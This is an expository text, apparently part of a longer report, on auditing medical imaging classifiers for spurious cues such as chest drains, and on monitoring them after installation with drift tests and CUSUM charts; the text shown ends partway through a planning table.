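An auditor who runs the model on several hundred chosen images, before anyone depends on its scores, is much more likely to spot a shortcut than a doctor who sees only a handful of relevant cases a year. The audit is easiest when the auditor already suspects a particular cue.

### Testing a suspected cue

The simplest test requires only the model's scores. The auditor sorts the test images into four groups, by whether the patient has the disease and whether the image contains the cue, and compares the model's performance across them. If the model does worse on diseased patients without the cue, that may be reason enough not to use it for them. The gap doesn't prove that the cue is responsible, because patients with and without the cue can differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. A more revealing test compares diseased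 patients who lack the cue with healthy patients who have it, as researchers in Munich did with chest drains. A model that doesn't rely on the cue should still give most of the diseased patients higher scores.

Adding the cue to an image, or removing it, gets around differences between patients because each image is compared with itself. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for this test. The auditor takes images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to class j, the class linked to the cue. The score is the share that switch to j once they contain the cue:

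spurious score = P(prediction with cue = j | prediction without cue ≠ j)

The ink experiment on moles allows a rough calculation of how much the device relied on ink. Without ink, the device flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles and left 90 unflagged. With ink, it flagged 58, so at least 41 of those 90 must have switched, which gives a score of at least 0.46. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on a cue above 0.85 and as normal below 0.1, so the device falls between the two.

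Drawing on real skin with ink is an unusually clean test because it leaves no digital editing artifacts. Software that erases a drain from an X-ray may leave a smudge that the model reacts to. An auditor can check for this by making an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. Image generators make more convincing edits, but *RoentMod* reports that earlier text-guided ones sometimes invented findings and that radiologists had not evaluated their output.

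Kale and Bajwa tested open models that answer questions about X-rays in words. They swapped each X-ray for one from another patient with the opposite label and, separately, made harmless changes, such as a rotation of up to two degrees. A model that reads the image should change its answer after the swap but not after the rotation. The difference between the rates at which answers changed in the two tests was 0.42 and 0.46 for two of the models, but only 0.09 and 0.08 for two others. These last two detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, although they fluently described the signs of a collapsed lung while denying that they were present. A small difference is strong evidence that a model barely uses the image, but a large one doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the two X-rays may differ in whether they show a chest drain as well as in disease.

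### Hiding the disease

If a model still performs well when the disease isn't visible, something else in the image must predict the label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tested this in *Mask of truth* (2024) on 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained networks on full images and on four masked versions, which either hid the lungs or showed only the lungs, using a precise outline or a rectangular box.

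The network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were hidden and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. The 0.47 is hard to interpret because the network had not been trained on X-rays with everything except the lungs blacked out, and because an effusion collects around the lung, where a tight outline may cut it off. When the visible region was a box instead of an outline, the AUC was 0.91.

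Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole box hidden provide better evidence. Their AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. The rest of the image therefore contains plenty of information about the label, but a network trained on full images may not use it.

Hiding the diseased region cannot expose a cue that lies inside it, as the eye results show. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, the AUC was close to guessing, at 0.58 for the outline and 0.44 for the box. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78. These results were more reassuring than the earlier ones, but when the researchers enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0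 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The network had apparently learned that a large disc means glaucoma, although disc size alone is not a sign of the disease.

### Breaking the link between cue and disease

A poor result at a new hospital has many possible causes, so external validation is not a decisive test for shortcuts, though it is often treated as one. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on the NIH collection. Networks trained with the lungs hidden had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, as would be expected if they had learned peculiarities of the Spanish training images. But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67, so the results did not distinguish the two kinds of network.

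The test is more informative if the auditor matches the images so that the disease is equally common with and without the suspected cue. If enough images break the usual link between cue and disease, the auditor can also select a second set in which that link is reversed. Müller and Berens (2026) used both kinds of set in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect effusion in CheXpert images in which 95% of the cases followed a pattern linking effusion to the patient's sex. The AUC was 0.79 on both the ordinary test set and a set with no link, but 0.46 on a set with the link reversed.

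An auditor who had compared only the first two sets would have seen no drop. The reversed set is artificial, and no hospital is likely to have such patients, but it exposed the shortcut without outside data. This method works for cues that vary within a hospital. If a marker appears on every X-ray from one hospital, the auditor needs images from elsewhere.

### Cues nobody has named

Most of these tests require someone to have thought of the cue first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three methods for finding groups of patients on whom a model fails for reasons nobody anticipated.

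In the first method, which they call schema completion, an expert lists the clinically important subtypes of a disease and labels the test images by subtype. They did this for 643 hip fractures. A model had found 98.1% of the fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. The method tests the listed subtypes thoroughly but can't detect poor performance on subtypes missing from the list, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

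In error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's false alarms and missed cases for anything they have in common. This is how the drain problem was found. Only suspicious groups then need labels, which takes much less work than labelling every group. The method depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern, and a rare but dangerous subtype may produce only one or two errors.

The third method is clustering, which groups images that the network represents similarly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the test images of each disease into two to five clusters, ignored the small ones and compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster contained a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The clustering didn't use drain labels, but anyone who looked through the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing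 the difference.

The same procedure missed a large performance gap on MURA, a collection of bone X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but the clusters barely separated the two groups. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. Failing to find a gap this way is therefore only weak evidence that a model is sound.

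Later researchers call this approach slice discovery, where a "slice" is a group of similar images. Olesen and colleagues made two useful changes. They added a small layer to the network, trained on the diagnosis, so that the clusters would reflect information relevant to the model's decisions. They also ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's score p and the truth y (1 for disease, 0 for none):

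Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The researchers clustered diseased and healthy patients separately. AUC can't be calculated for a cluster of diseased patients because it has no healthy patients to rank them against, but a Brier score can. This search recovered the drain shortcut and led to the heart-monitor wires. To check the wires, the researchers labelled only 400 images, with 100 from each of four clusters: the best and worst among patients with atelectasis, and the best and worst among those without it.

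An auditor still has to look at each cluster and work out what its images share, which may be more than one possible cue. The best and worst pneumothorax clusters, for example, also differed in the patients' other diseases. The auditor then has to test any suspected cue by editing or matching.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for misleading cues. A program breaks the model's internal representation into features and, for each feature, produces a row of X-rays in which it is strongest. An AI judge then scores the feature from 0, for real evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for a device, border or other misleading cue. However, the judge is told that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, so success with drains would be weak evidence that the method can find cues nobody has named.

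### Clustering by image texture

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), Halimi, Themyr and Abreu of the imaging company AZmed use a Fourier transform to measure how much of each image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail, then group images whose profiles have the same form. They don't use the network's representation because, they argue, training teaches a network to suppress irrelevant variation, so clusters based on its representation may miss problems in the image signal.

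One study trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on three other collections. For effusion in the NIH images, the overall AUC was 0.835, and it stayed between 0.824 and 0.863 when patients were divided by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. A conventional subgroup analysis like this would have missed the worst slice that the study's method found, where the AUC was 0.645.

The figure is probably too pessimistic, since the worst of several groups will look bad partly by chance. To address this, the researchers ran a separate experiment comparing their clusters with random ones of the same size and disease mix. AUC varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. Across nine combinations of disease and collection, the networks did worse on the images with the most unusual profiles in seven and better in two.

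The disagreement over whether to examine a model's representation or image texture matters less for shortcuts than for image faults. A model can only use a cue that is present in its representation, so that is the natural place to search for a shortcut. Texture is a better guide to blurred, noisy or oddly processed images, but a group of images with similar texture doesn't identify the cue, if there is one.

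### Whether heat maps reveal unknown shortcuts

Heat maps gave little help to the clinicians in the Michigan experiment, but they might help an auditor, who has more time and can look at hundreds of them. To test whether heat maps expose reliance on a cue, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital's tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. Because the researchers had planted the cues, they knew what a correct heat map should show.

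On the study's scale for comparing two heat maps, 1 means identical, about 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate match, and 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak one. When a network relied on the hospital tag and the tag was in the image, four types of heat map scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag, a reasonable result for a known, visible cue. But maps from a normal network that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur.

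An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may review images that don't contain it. On such images, three of the four methods produced maps that matched only weakly (0.35 to 0.39) between the network that relied on the tag and the normal network, so the shortcut still had some effect on the maps. This difference is of little use to a hospital that has one model and no normal version to compare it with.

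The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the model relied on a planted cue and people saw no explanation, the median rating was 4. It was 3 when they saw a heat map or one of two other kinds of explanation, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about possible cues and used a method that tests a concept chosen by the user. These results may not apply to radiologists reading X-rays.

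Later work has not settled the matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, but it too evaluates them by comparing models with and without the shortcut. *RoentMod* cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the network's weights, which suggests that some maps mostly trace edges in the image. An auditor can check for this by resetting a network's last layers and correlating the old and new maps, a test that *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes on 200 X-rays. Maps that hardly change reveal little about what the network learned.

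Examining many maps together is more promising than examining one. SpRAy, a 2019 method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), clusters the maps of many images so that an auditor can review a few typical patterns.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR. It compares the model under audit with one trained to detect the suspected attribute and one trained on balanced data. For each model, OSCAR divides the heat maps into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain.

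They tried this on effusion and sex in CheXpert, with 10,000 training images, all but 50 of which followed the pattern. For one network the correlation was 0.90 to 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added exceptions to the training data. How well the network encoded sex hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.924 in the most skewed version and 0.909 in the balanced one. OSCAR therefore measured something closer to how much the network used sex than to how well it could detect it. But the auditor must name the attribute, label the images and train two more models, so OSCAR can only locate a cue that someone already suspects. A hospital that has bought a finished product will rarely have the training data needed to run OSCAR.

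### How many images an audit needs

A small audit can miss a large problem. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about this many diseased patients:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 patients with the disease. If 1% of images show the disease, a random sample would have to contain about 24,600 images to include that many.

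The shortage is worse in the subgroups that matter most. Suppose 20% of patients with a pneumothorax have no drain. To measure sensitivity in that group with the same precision, the auditor needs 1,230 patients with a pneumothorax, which takes 123,000 randomly chosen images. Kale and Bajwa had 432 positive images for each finding, enough for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Within one sex and age band they had only 72, which widened the margin to as much as 12 points.

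Sensitivity depends only on diseased patients, so hospitals can avoid most of this work by searching past reports for them and deliberately collecting more from the rare group, rather than sampling at random. This search is also biased, because it cannot find a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed. Repeated X-rays of one patient should not count as separate cases, or a few patients with drains could dominate the sample.

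A large gap takes far fewer patients to detect than a small one. The invented model that finds 90% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 55% without has a gap of 35 points. With 50 patients in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 16 points, so 100 patients would be enough to expose the problem, but not to show that a repaired model had no gap left.

### Repairs and their limits

Balancing the training data is the simplest repair. Developers show the network the rare combinations, such as a pneumothorax without a drain, more often during training. They can also try to separate the disease from the cue inside the network. Müller and Berens split the representation into a part z₁, which predicts the disease, and a part z₂, which predicts the cue. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence D between the two parts:

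total loss = prediction error + λ D(z₁, z₂)

A larger λ means a stronger penalty. The study compared several ways of measuring D, alone and combined with balancing. The retinal scans in the table had an artificial cue, a filter that removed a narrow band of detail.

| Training method | Chest X-rays, ordinary test | Chest X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
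| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Separation (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Balancing and separation (distance correlation) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Separation (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On chest X-rays, balancing produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding separation raised the result by a further 0.01, which is well within the variation between runs. Separation by mutual information did as well without balancing but took 52 minutes to train, compared with two. The combination looks more useful on the retinal scans, though the results for balancing alone varied a lot there. The repairs also raised the AUC on the ordinary chest X-ray test, so in this case the hospital would not have had to give up accuracy to gain robustness.

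These repairs require a label for the cue on every training image, and the benchmark covered one known cue at a time. A network that can no longer use one cue may switch to another, as happened with the knee X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues doubt that resampling will work across many hospitals, because developers may not know how common the disease is at each one or may have too few images of the rare combinations.

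One proposed repair is to train the network on a related disease that is not linked to the cue, then retrain only the last layer on the disease of interest. In one test, a network was trained to recognise pneumonia in balanced data, and then heart failure in data where it coincided perfectly with older age. On patients in whom age and heart failure were unrelated, the AUC was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) for ordinary training. The test set had only 111 patients, and the intervals overlap slightly. Developers don't need to know the exact skew in the second dataset, but they do need clean data on a related disease.

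Kina and Petersen leave the network alone and correct its scores. They reason that a model trained on skewed data learns a different disease rate for patients with and without the cue, so the remedy is to convert both groups to the same rate. In odds, with π for the rate in the patient's group and π* for the common rate:

corrected odds = original odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain, and the correction adjusts both groups to a common rate of 50%. A patient with a drain who scores 0.60 has odds of 1.5. The correction divides these odds by 3, which lowers the score to 0.33. A patient without a drain who scores 0.40 has odds of 0.67. The correction multiplies these odds by 3, which raises the score to 0.67 and ranks the untreated patient above the treated one.

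This kind of correction, fitted separately for each group, raised the CheXpert network's AUC to 0.73 on images that reversed the usual pattern. It also lowered the AUC to 0.73 on images that followed the pattern, but this was not a real loss, because most of the original 0.995 came from recognising drains. The correction seems to have gone too far for the two foundation models. MedSigLIP's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on the reversed images but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the others, so it then performed better on images where the cue was misleading.

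To use the formula, the hospital would need a reliable drain detector or a person to check whether each new patient has a drain. The formula also leaves the order of patients within each group unchanged, so in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would have the same effect as lowering the threshold. The model would find more of the untreated pneumothoraces but also raise more false alarms, and it would be no better at telling untreated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs.

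Achara and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of the image regions that OSCAR had identified. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% for one chest X-ray network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. In photographs of faces, where the cue was concentrated in one area, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% for one network. Clues to a patient's sex seem to be spread across much of a chest X-ray, so there is no small region to suppress.

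### An audit before first use

In 2022, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed the medical algorithmic audit, which starts from the clinical task and the harm that errors could cause. Auditors then review the model's errors, compare subgroups and try to make it fail. A hospital could apply the same approach to shortcuts in seven steps.

1. Write down which decision the model will affect and which patients it must not miss, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax. Set the lowest acceptable sensitivity for them before seeing any results.
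2. Ask the developer which hospitals and scanners supplied the training images, how common the disease was at each and where the labels came from. Ask radiographers and nurses what else tends to appear in images of these patients, and list every treatment, device, marker and scanner that could be a cue.
3. Collect recent local images from about 250 patients with the disease and at least as many without it. Add cases until each critical group has at least 50, and more if the hospital needs a precise figure. Confirm the diagnoses with later scans or treatment records where possible.
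4. Run the model without showing clinicians the results. Calculate sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will actually use, separately for patients with and without each suspected cue.
5. Investigate the largest gaps by adding or removing the cue in the same images, with a control edit elsewhere. If editing is impractical, compare diseased patients who lack the cue with healthy patients who have it.
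6. Have a radiologist review the missed cases and false alarms for patterns that nobody listed. If the developer gives access to the model's representation, cluster the images as well. Take any new suspect back to step 4.
7. Approve the model, restrict it to patients for whom it works, or return it to the developer. After a repair, repeat the audit on images that played no part in the repair, and keep a set of test images for use when a scanner or its software changes.

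## Monitoring that could detect a cue failure after installation

An audit tests a model on images from one period, and a scanner software update the following month can make the audit out of date. To notice when this happens, a hospital has to keep monitoring the images and their metadata, the model's scores, or the model's errors once the true diagnoses are known.

| Signal | What the hospital measures | How soon | Main cost | Cue failures it can miss |
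|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and metadata | Scanner, software version and protocol; features of the images | The same day for metadata, weeks or months for image features | Staff time to investigate alarms | Cues that the metadata do not record and that affect too few images |
| Scores | Share of patients flagged, average score | Days to weeks | Little beyond storage | Failures in which new false alarms offset new misses |
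| Errors | Missed cases and false alarms | Weeks to years | Radiologists' time and follow-up of patients | Failures in small groups, and misses that nobody discovers |

### Images and their metadata

Every medical image file has a header that records details such as the scanner's model, software version and settings. Checking headers costs almost nothing. In Grampian, a weekly list of software versions would have shown the update on each mammography machine as it happened. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record these scanner details when they accept an AI model and re-evaluate the model when the details change. But a header won't show that nurses have started to draw rings around moles, or that fewer patients have a chest drain.

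Software can look for such changes in the images themselves. A drift test takes a reference set of images, X, from a period when the model worked, and a recent set, Y. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the test measures how far apart the two sets are. One common measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = ‖ mean φ(X) − mean φ(Y) ‖²

The function φ expands each list into a longer one, so that the two averages can differ even if the typical image is the same but the images have become more varied. Some distance always arises by chance. The software therefore pools the images, shuffles them into two random sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. Badea and colleagues used 200 images in each set and 999 shuffles. If b of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, then:

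p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

With b = 4, p is 0.005. A hospital that ran the test every week and raised an alarm whenever p was below 0.05 would have two or three false alarms a year.

An alarm doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and ran two models on them. A test for changes in the data raised an alarm in 97% of cases when applied to the models' internal representations and in 52% when applied to their raw scores. Yet the distance between representations predicted how much the models' Brier scores worsened no better than a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. Using the change in the average predicted probability instead gave less than half the error of that guess, but it was worse than guessing at predicting falls in AUC. The alterations were artificial,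 and both models were mediocre even on the unaltered images (AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71). Still, the results support the argument in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for losses in performance.

### Drift in real chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues ran drift tests on 239,235 chest X-rays that the Ontario hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. One test compared 512 numbers summarising each image, another compared the classifier's 14 scores, and a third combined the two. To look for the effect of COVID-19, they repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods.

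The combined test was the one that detected the arrival of COVID-19, while the average AUC barely changed. It also detected the end of the first wave. The AUC was unlikely to reflect the new disease because it was averaged over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19. Software also generated the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can make such labels less accurate and so hide a real loss of performance.

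In further experiments, they artificially changed the mix of patients, with 4,000 images in each set. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in inpatients or in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sample size also mattered. When they added men to the recent set, the test needed a 40% increase to detect the change with 4,000 images, and it never detected the change with 500. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, by which time the model could have missed many patients.

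The study also doesn't show how quickly a drift test would detect a new scanner, because the researchers kept only images from the ten most-used devices. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* provides more relevant evidence. It simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day, and its charts detected a switch from the NIH collection to the Spanish PadChest collection. But that switch, from one country's hospital to another's, is a much bigger change than a software update.

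### The model's scores

The simplest thing to track is the share of patients the model flags, since its scores are available as soon as it runs. In Grampian, Mia's recall rate rose so sharply after the update that charting each machine separately would have revealed the problem within about a month. A single chart for the whole region would have shown it much less clearly at first. If one of five equally busy machines goes from recalling 11% of women to recalling 30%, the regional rate rises only from 11% to 15%.

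A steady flag rate can hide a failure. The invented pneumothorax model from the beginning flags 90 of 1,000 patients, 72 of them sick and 18 healthy. If drains became less common among the sick patients and more common among the healthy ones, the model might still flag 90 patients, but 50 would be sick and 40 healthy.

Another approach is to check each score as it appears. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that uses an ensemble of models to estimate how uncertain a brain-bleed detector's predictions are, so that clinicians can treat the doubtful ones with more care. This could work well for unusual scans but is less promising for shortcuts, because models that learned from similar data may have learned the same shortcut and so agree on the wrong answer.

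### Errors against later diagnoses

Errors are the most direct evidence of harm, but they take the longest to collect. A second X-ray may reveal a missed pneumothorax within hours, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

An overall error rate also reacts slowly when the failure affects only a few patients. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.90, and a change at the hospital lowers it to 0.60 in a group that supplies 10% of the patients with the disease. Overall sensitivity falls only to 0.87. The number of confirmed positive cases that a hospital needs to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is about:

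n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting a real fall) at 80%. The last column assumes the hospital confirms 200 cases a year.

| What the hospital tracks | Change in sensitivity | Positives needed in that group | Positives needed overall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.90 to 0.87 | 840 | 840 | About 4 years |
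| The affected group | 0.90 to 0.60 | 11 | About 110 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are normal approximations, which are rough for a group of 11. An exact calculation shows that if the hospital raises an alarm at four or more misses among 11 patients, the power is only 70%. With 13 patients, the power is 83% and the chance of a false alarm is 3%. Monitoring the group still has a very large advantage, but the hospital has to know which group to monitor. Monitoring every group doesn't solve this problem, since 20 groups with a 5% false-alarm rate each would produce an average of one false alarm per check.

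### A control chart for missed cases

The calculation above assumes a single check after a fixed number of patients. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every patient instead. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, explain the method for surgeons who want to monitor their complications. For an imaging model, the event to count is a missed case. After the i-th confirmed case, the chart's value is:

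Xᵢ = max(0, Xᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

Wᵢ = ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the model missed the case

Wᵢ = ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if the model found it

Here θ₀ is the acceptable miss rate and θ₁ is the rate the hospital wants to detect. For the affected group in the example, these are 0.10 and 0.40, so each miss adds 1.39 to the value and each case the model finds subtracts 0.41. The value never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot cancel out later misses.

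The hospital investigates when the value exceeds a limit, h. If h is 3, then two misses, a found case and another miss would take the chart to 1.39, 2.77, 2.37 and 3.75, setting off an alarm at the fourth patient. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With these numbers, a limit of 3 gives on average one false alarm in about 190 confirmed cases, and detects the fall in sensitivity after nine or ten confirmed cases. If the group supplies 20 confirmed cases a year, the hospital can expect a false alarm about once a decade and a real alarm about six months after sensitivity falls.

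### When the model influences its own marks

Both calculations assume that the hospital knows which patients have the disease. In practice, the hospital often uses the radiologist's final report instead, as the five societies suggest, but the radiologist may have seen the model's output before writing it.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 60 of them, so its true sensitivity is 60%. If radiologists read the images independently and find 30 of the other 40, the hospital's records show 90 cases and the model's apparent sensitivity is 67%. If the radiologists have come to rely on the model and find only 10 of the 40, the records show 70 cases and its apparent sensitivity is 86%. The model's apparent sensitivity therefore rises as radiologists defer to it more. A similar distortion occurs if only the patients the model flags get a confirmatory scan.

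Reading reports automatically makes monitoring easier but doesn't remove this problem. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (2025) used a language model to find brain bleeds in radiology reports and compared them with the results of a product from Aidoc. The comparison revealed useful patterns, such as that the odds of a false alarm from the product were about seven times as high on Philips scanners. But in a sample of 200 cases that the researchers checked, radiologists using the product had a sensitivity of 0.936, so their reports would have left out some bleeds however well the language model read them.

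In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) consider it unrealistic to establish the truth for every patient. They suggest that hospitals review a sample that includes known misses and disagreements between the model and the radiologist. This finds errors efficiently, but it cannot find a case that both the model and the radiologist missed.

### Re-reading cases the model called normal

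Radiologists can find abnormalities the model missed by re-reading a random sample of the X-rays it called normal, as Nash and colleagues suggest for autonomous reporting. For these readings to be independent, the hospital would have to hide the model's result from the radiologists, which it could do by mixing these X-rays into the ordinary worklist.

In the autonomous reporting example from earlier, the software issued 353 normal reports for every 1,000 X-rays, and 3 of them were wrong. After the hospital installed a new scanner, it issued 365 per 1,000, and 15 were wrong. If radiologists re-read 150 X-rays that the software reported as normal, and the hospital investigates whenever they find four or more misses, it has an 87% chance of detecting the new error rate and a 4% chance of a false alarm at the old one. At a minute or two per X-ray, the re-reading takes two and a half to five hours.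 The calculation assumes that the radiologists make no mistakes, so the hospital should confirm any apparent miss with a second reader or a later scan.

A purely random sample includes too few images from a small group to check it well. If the new scanner took only 5% of the X-rays, the sample would include seven or eight of its images. The hospital can re-read more images from that scanner, or more without a drain, but it must then weight the results to match the current mix of patients when estimating the overall error rate. Kore and colleagues point out that a sample with fixed quotas gives a misleading error rate once that mix has changed.

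### What Mayo Clinic's monitoring caught

Cook and colleagues describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, monitors 17 algorithms its own team developed. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and most of them outline organs or process images and do not diagnose disease.

Since spring 2024, automatic alerts have reported technical failures daily, and the team has reviewed usage, failures and drift weekly and each algorithm in depth yearly. The weekly checks include control charts, statistical comparisons of scanner settings and patient characteristics, and an alert for each new scanner model.

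The team found two failures simply by counting how often each algorithm ran and noticing when a count fell to zero. In one case, MRI staff had changed the text that described a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to an algorithm that maps nerve pathways. In the other, changes to the computer systems had cut off a prostate algorithm, which the team then retired because an alternative was already in use for other purposes. Before the monitoring began, the team often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

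A third problem took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on scans from new photon-counting CT machines. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Each reported failure looked like a separate problem until the annual review compared the scanners. The image size and thin slices caused the failures, so the team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm while developing a new version. Meanwhile, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median time from 19 to 44 minutes.

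All three failures were easy to notice because the algorithm produced nothing and somebody was waiting for the result. A cue failure, however, produces an ordinary-looking score. Mayo relies on people to notice outputs that are complete but wrong, and the team compares outputs with specialist-corrected outlines for only three algorithms. The account is therefore good evidence that monitoring catches broken connections and incompatible scanners, but it contains no example of monitoring catching a shortcut. Cook and colleagues also don't report what the monitoring cost.

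### One monitoring system for two hospital groups

Few hospitals have a team like Mayo's, so a shared service could be useful. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested one at two large NHS organisations, in Leeds and Glasgow. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The service belongs to Newton's Tree, a company that employs some of the researchers. The team ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, so the test did not affect patient care. On average, results reached the dashboard 20 seconds after an image arrived.

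The first of the service's three measures was each image's distance from the average image. At Leeds, it marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Poor positioning was the most common reason, and 16 images contained an implant or medical device. The researchers had set the threshold to mark a little under a tenth of these same images, so the count of 78 is not itself a sign of drift. The measure would also be unlikely to mark an image as unusual because of a common cue, such as a drain in a hospital that sees many of them.

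The second measure was a CUSUM chart of each product's findings, adjusted for the patient's age and sex. If p is the expected probability of a finding in a given patient and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, then:

Wᵢ = ln(2/(1 + p)) if the model reports the finding

Wᵢ = ln(1/(1 + p)) if it does not

A finding adds 0.60 to the chart for a patient with an expected probability of 10%, but only 0.29 for a patient with an expected probability of 50%, because the finding is less surprising in the second patient. A second chart tested for a halving of the odds. Most charts stayed within their limits, but four raised an alarm, including one for too many chest masses and one for too few calcified aortas. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance. They also did not compare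 the findings with true diagnoses, so it is not known whether any alarm marked a real error.

The third measure was how often readers accepted the products' findings. Eight readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. The acceptance rate was stable in Leeds but rose in Glasgow, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The Glasgow readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the products were right. The study had no true diagnoses, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

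According to *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report Final*, which the UK's medical device regulator published in 2025, an interim analysis found that the Glasgow X-rays fell into four distinct clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. The researchers could not follow this up in the full study because the system kept its raw data for only 30 days, and they tried to extract the Glasgow data after that.

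The study showed that the service can run in two hospital groups with different systems, but not that it can detect a failure. Luis and colleagues suggest that sharing a platform could save money, but they did not measure the cost and left staffing and expenses to future work.

### A monitoring plan aimed at cues

A hospital that has audited a model can build its monitoring around the audit's list of suspected cues and the model's sensitivity with and without each one. The limits below are starting points for a chest X-ray model. According to the regulator's report, there is still no established method for setting them.

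| What to record | How often to check | Alarm limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
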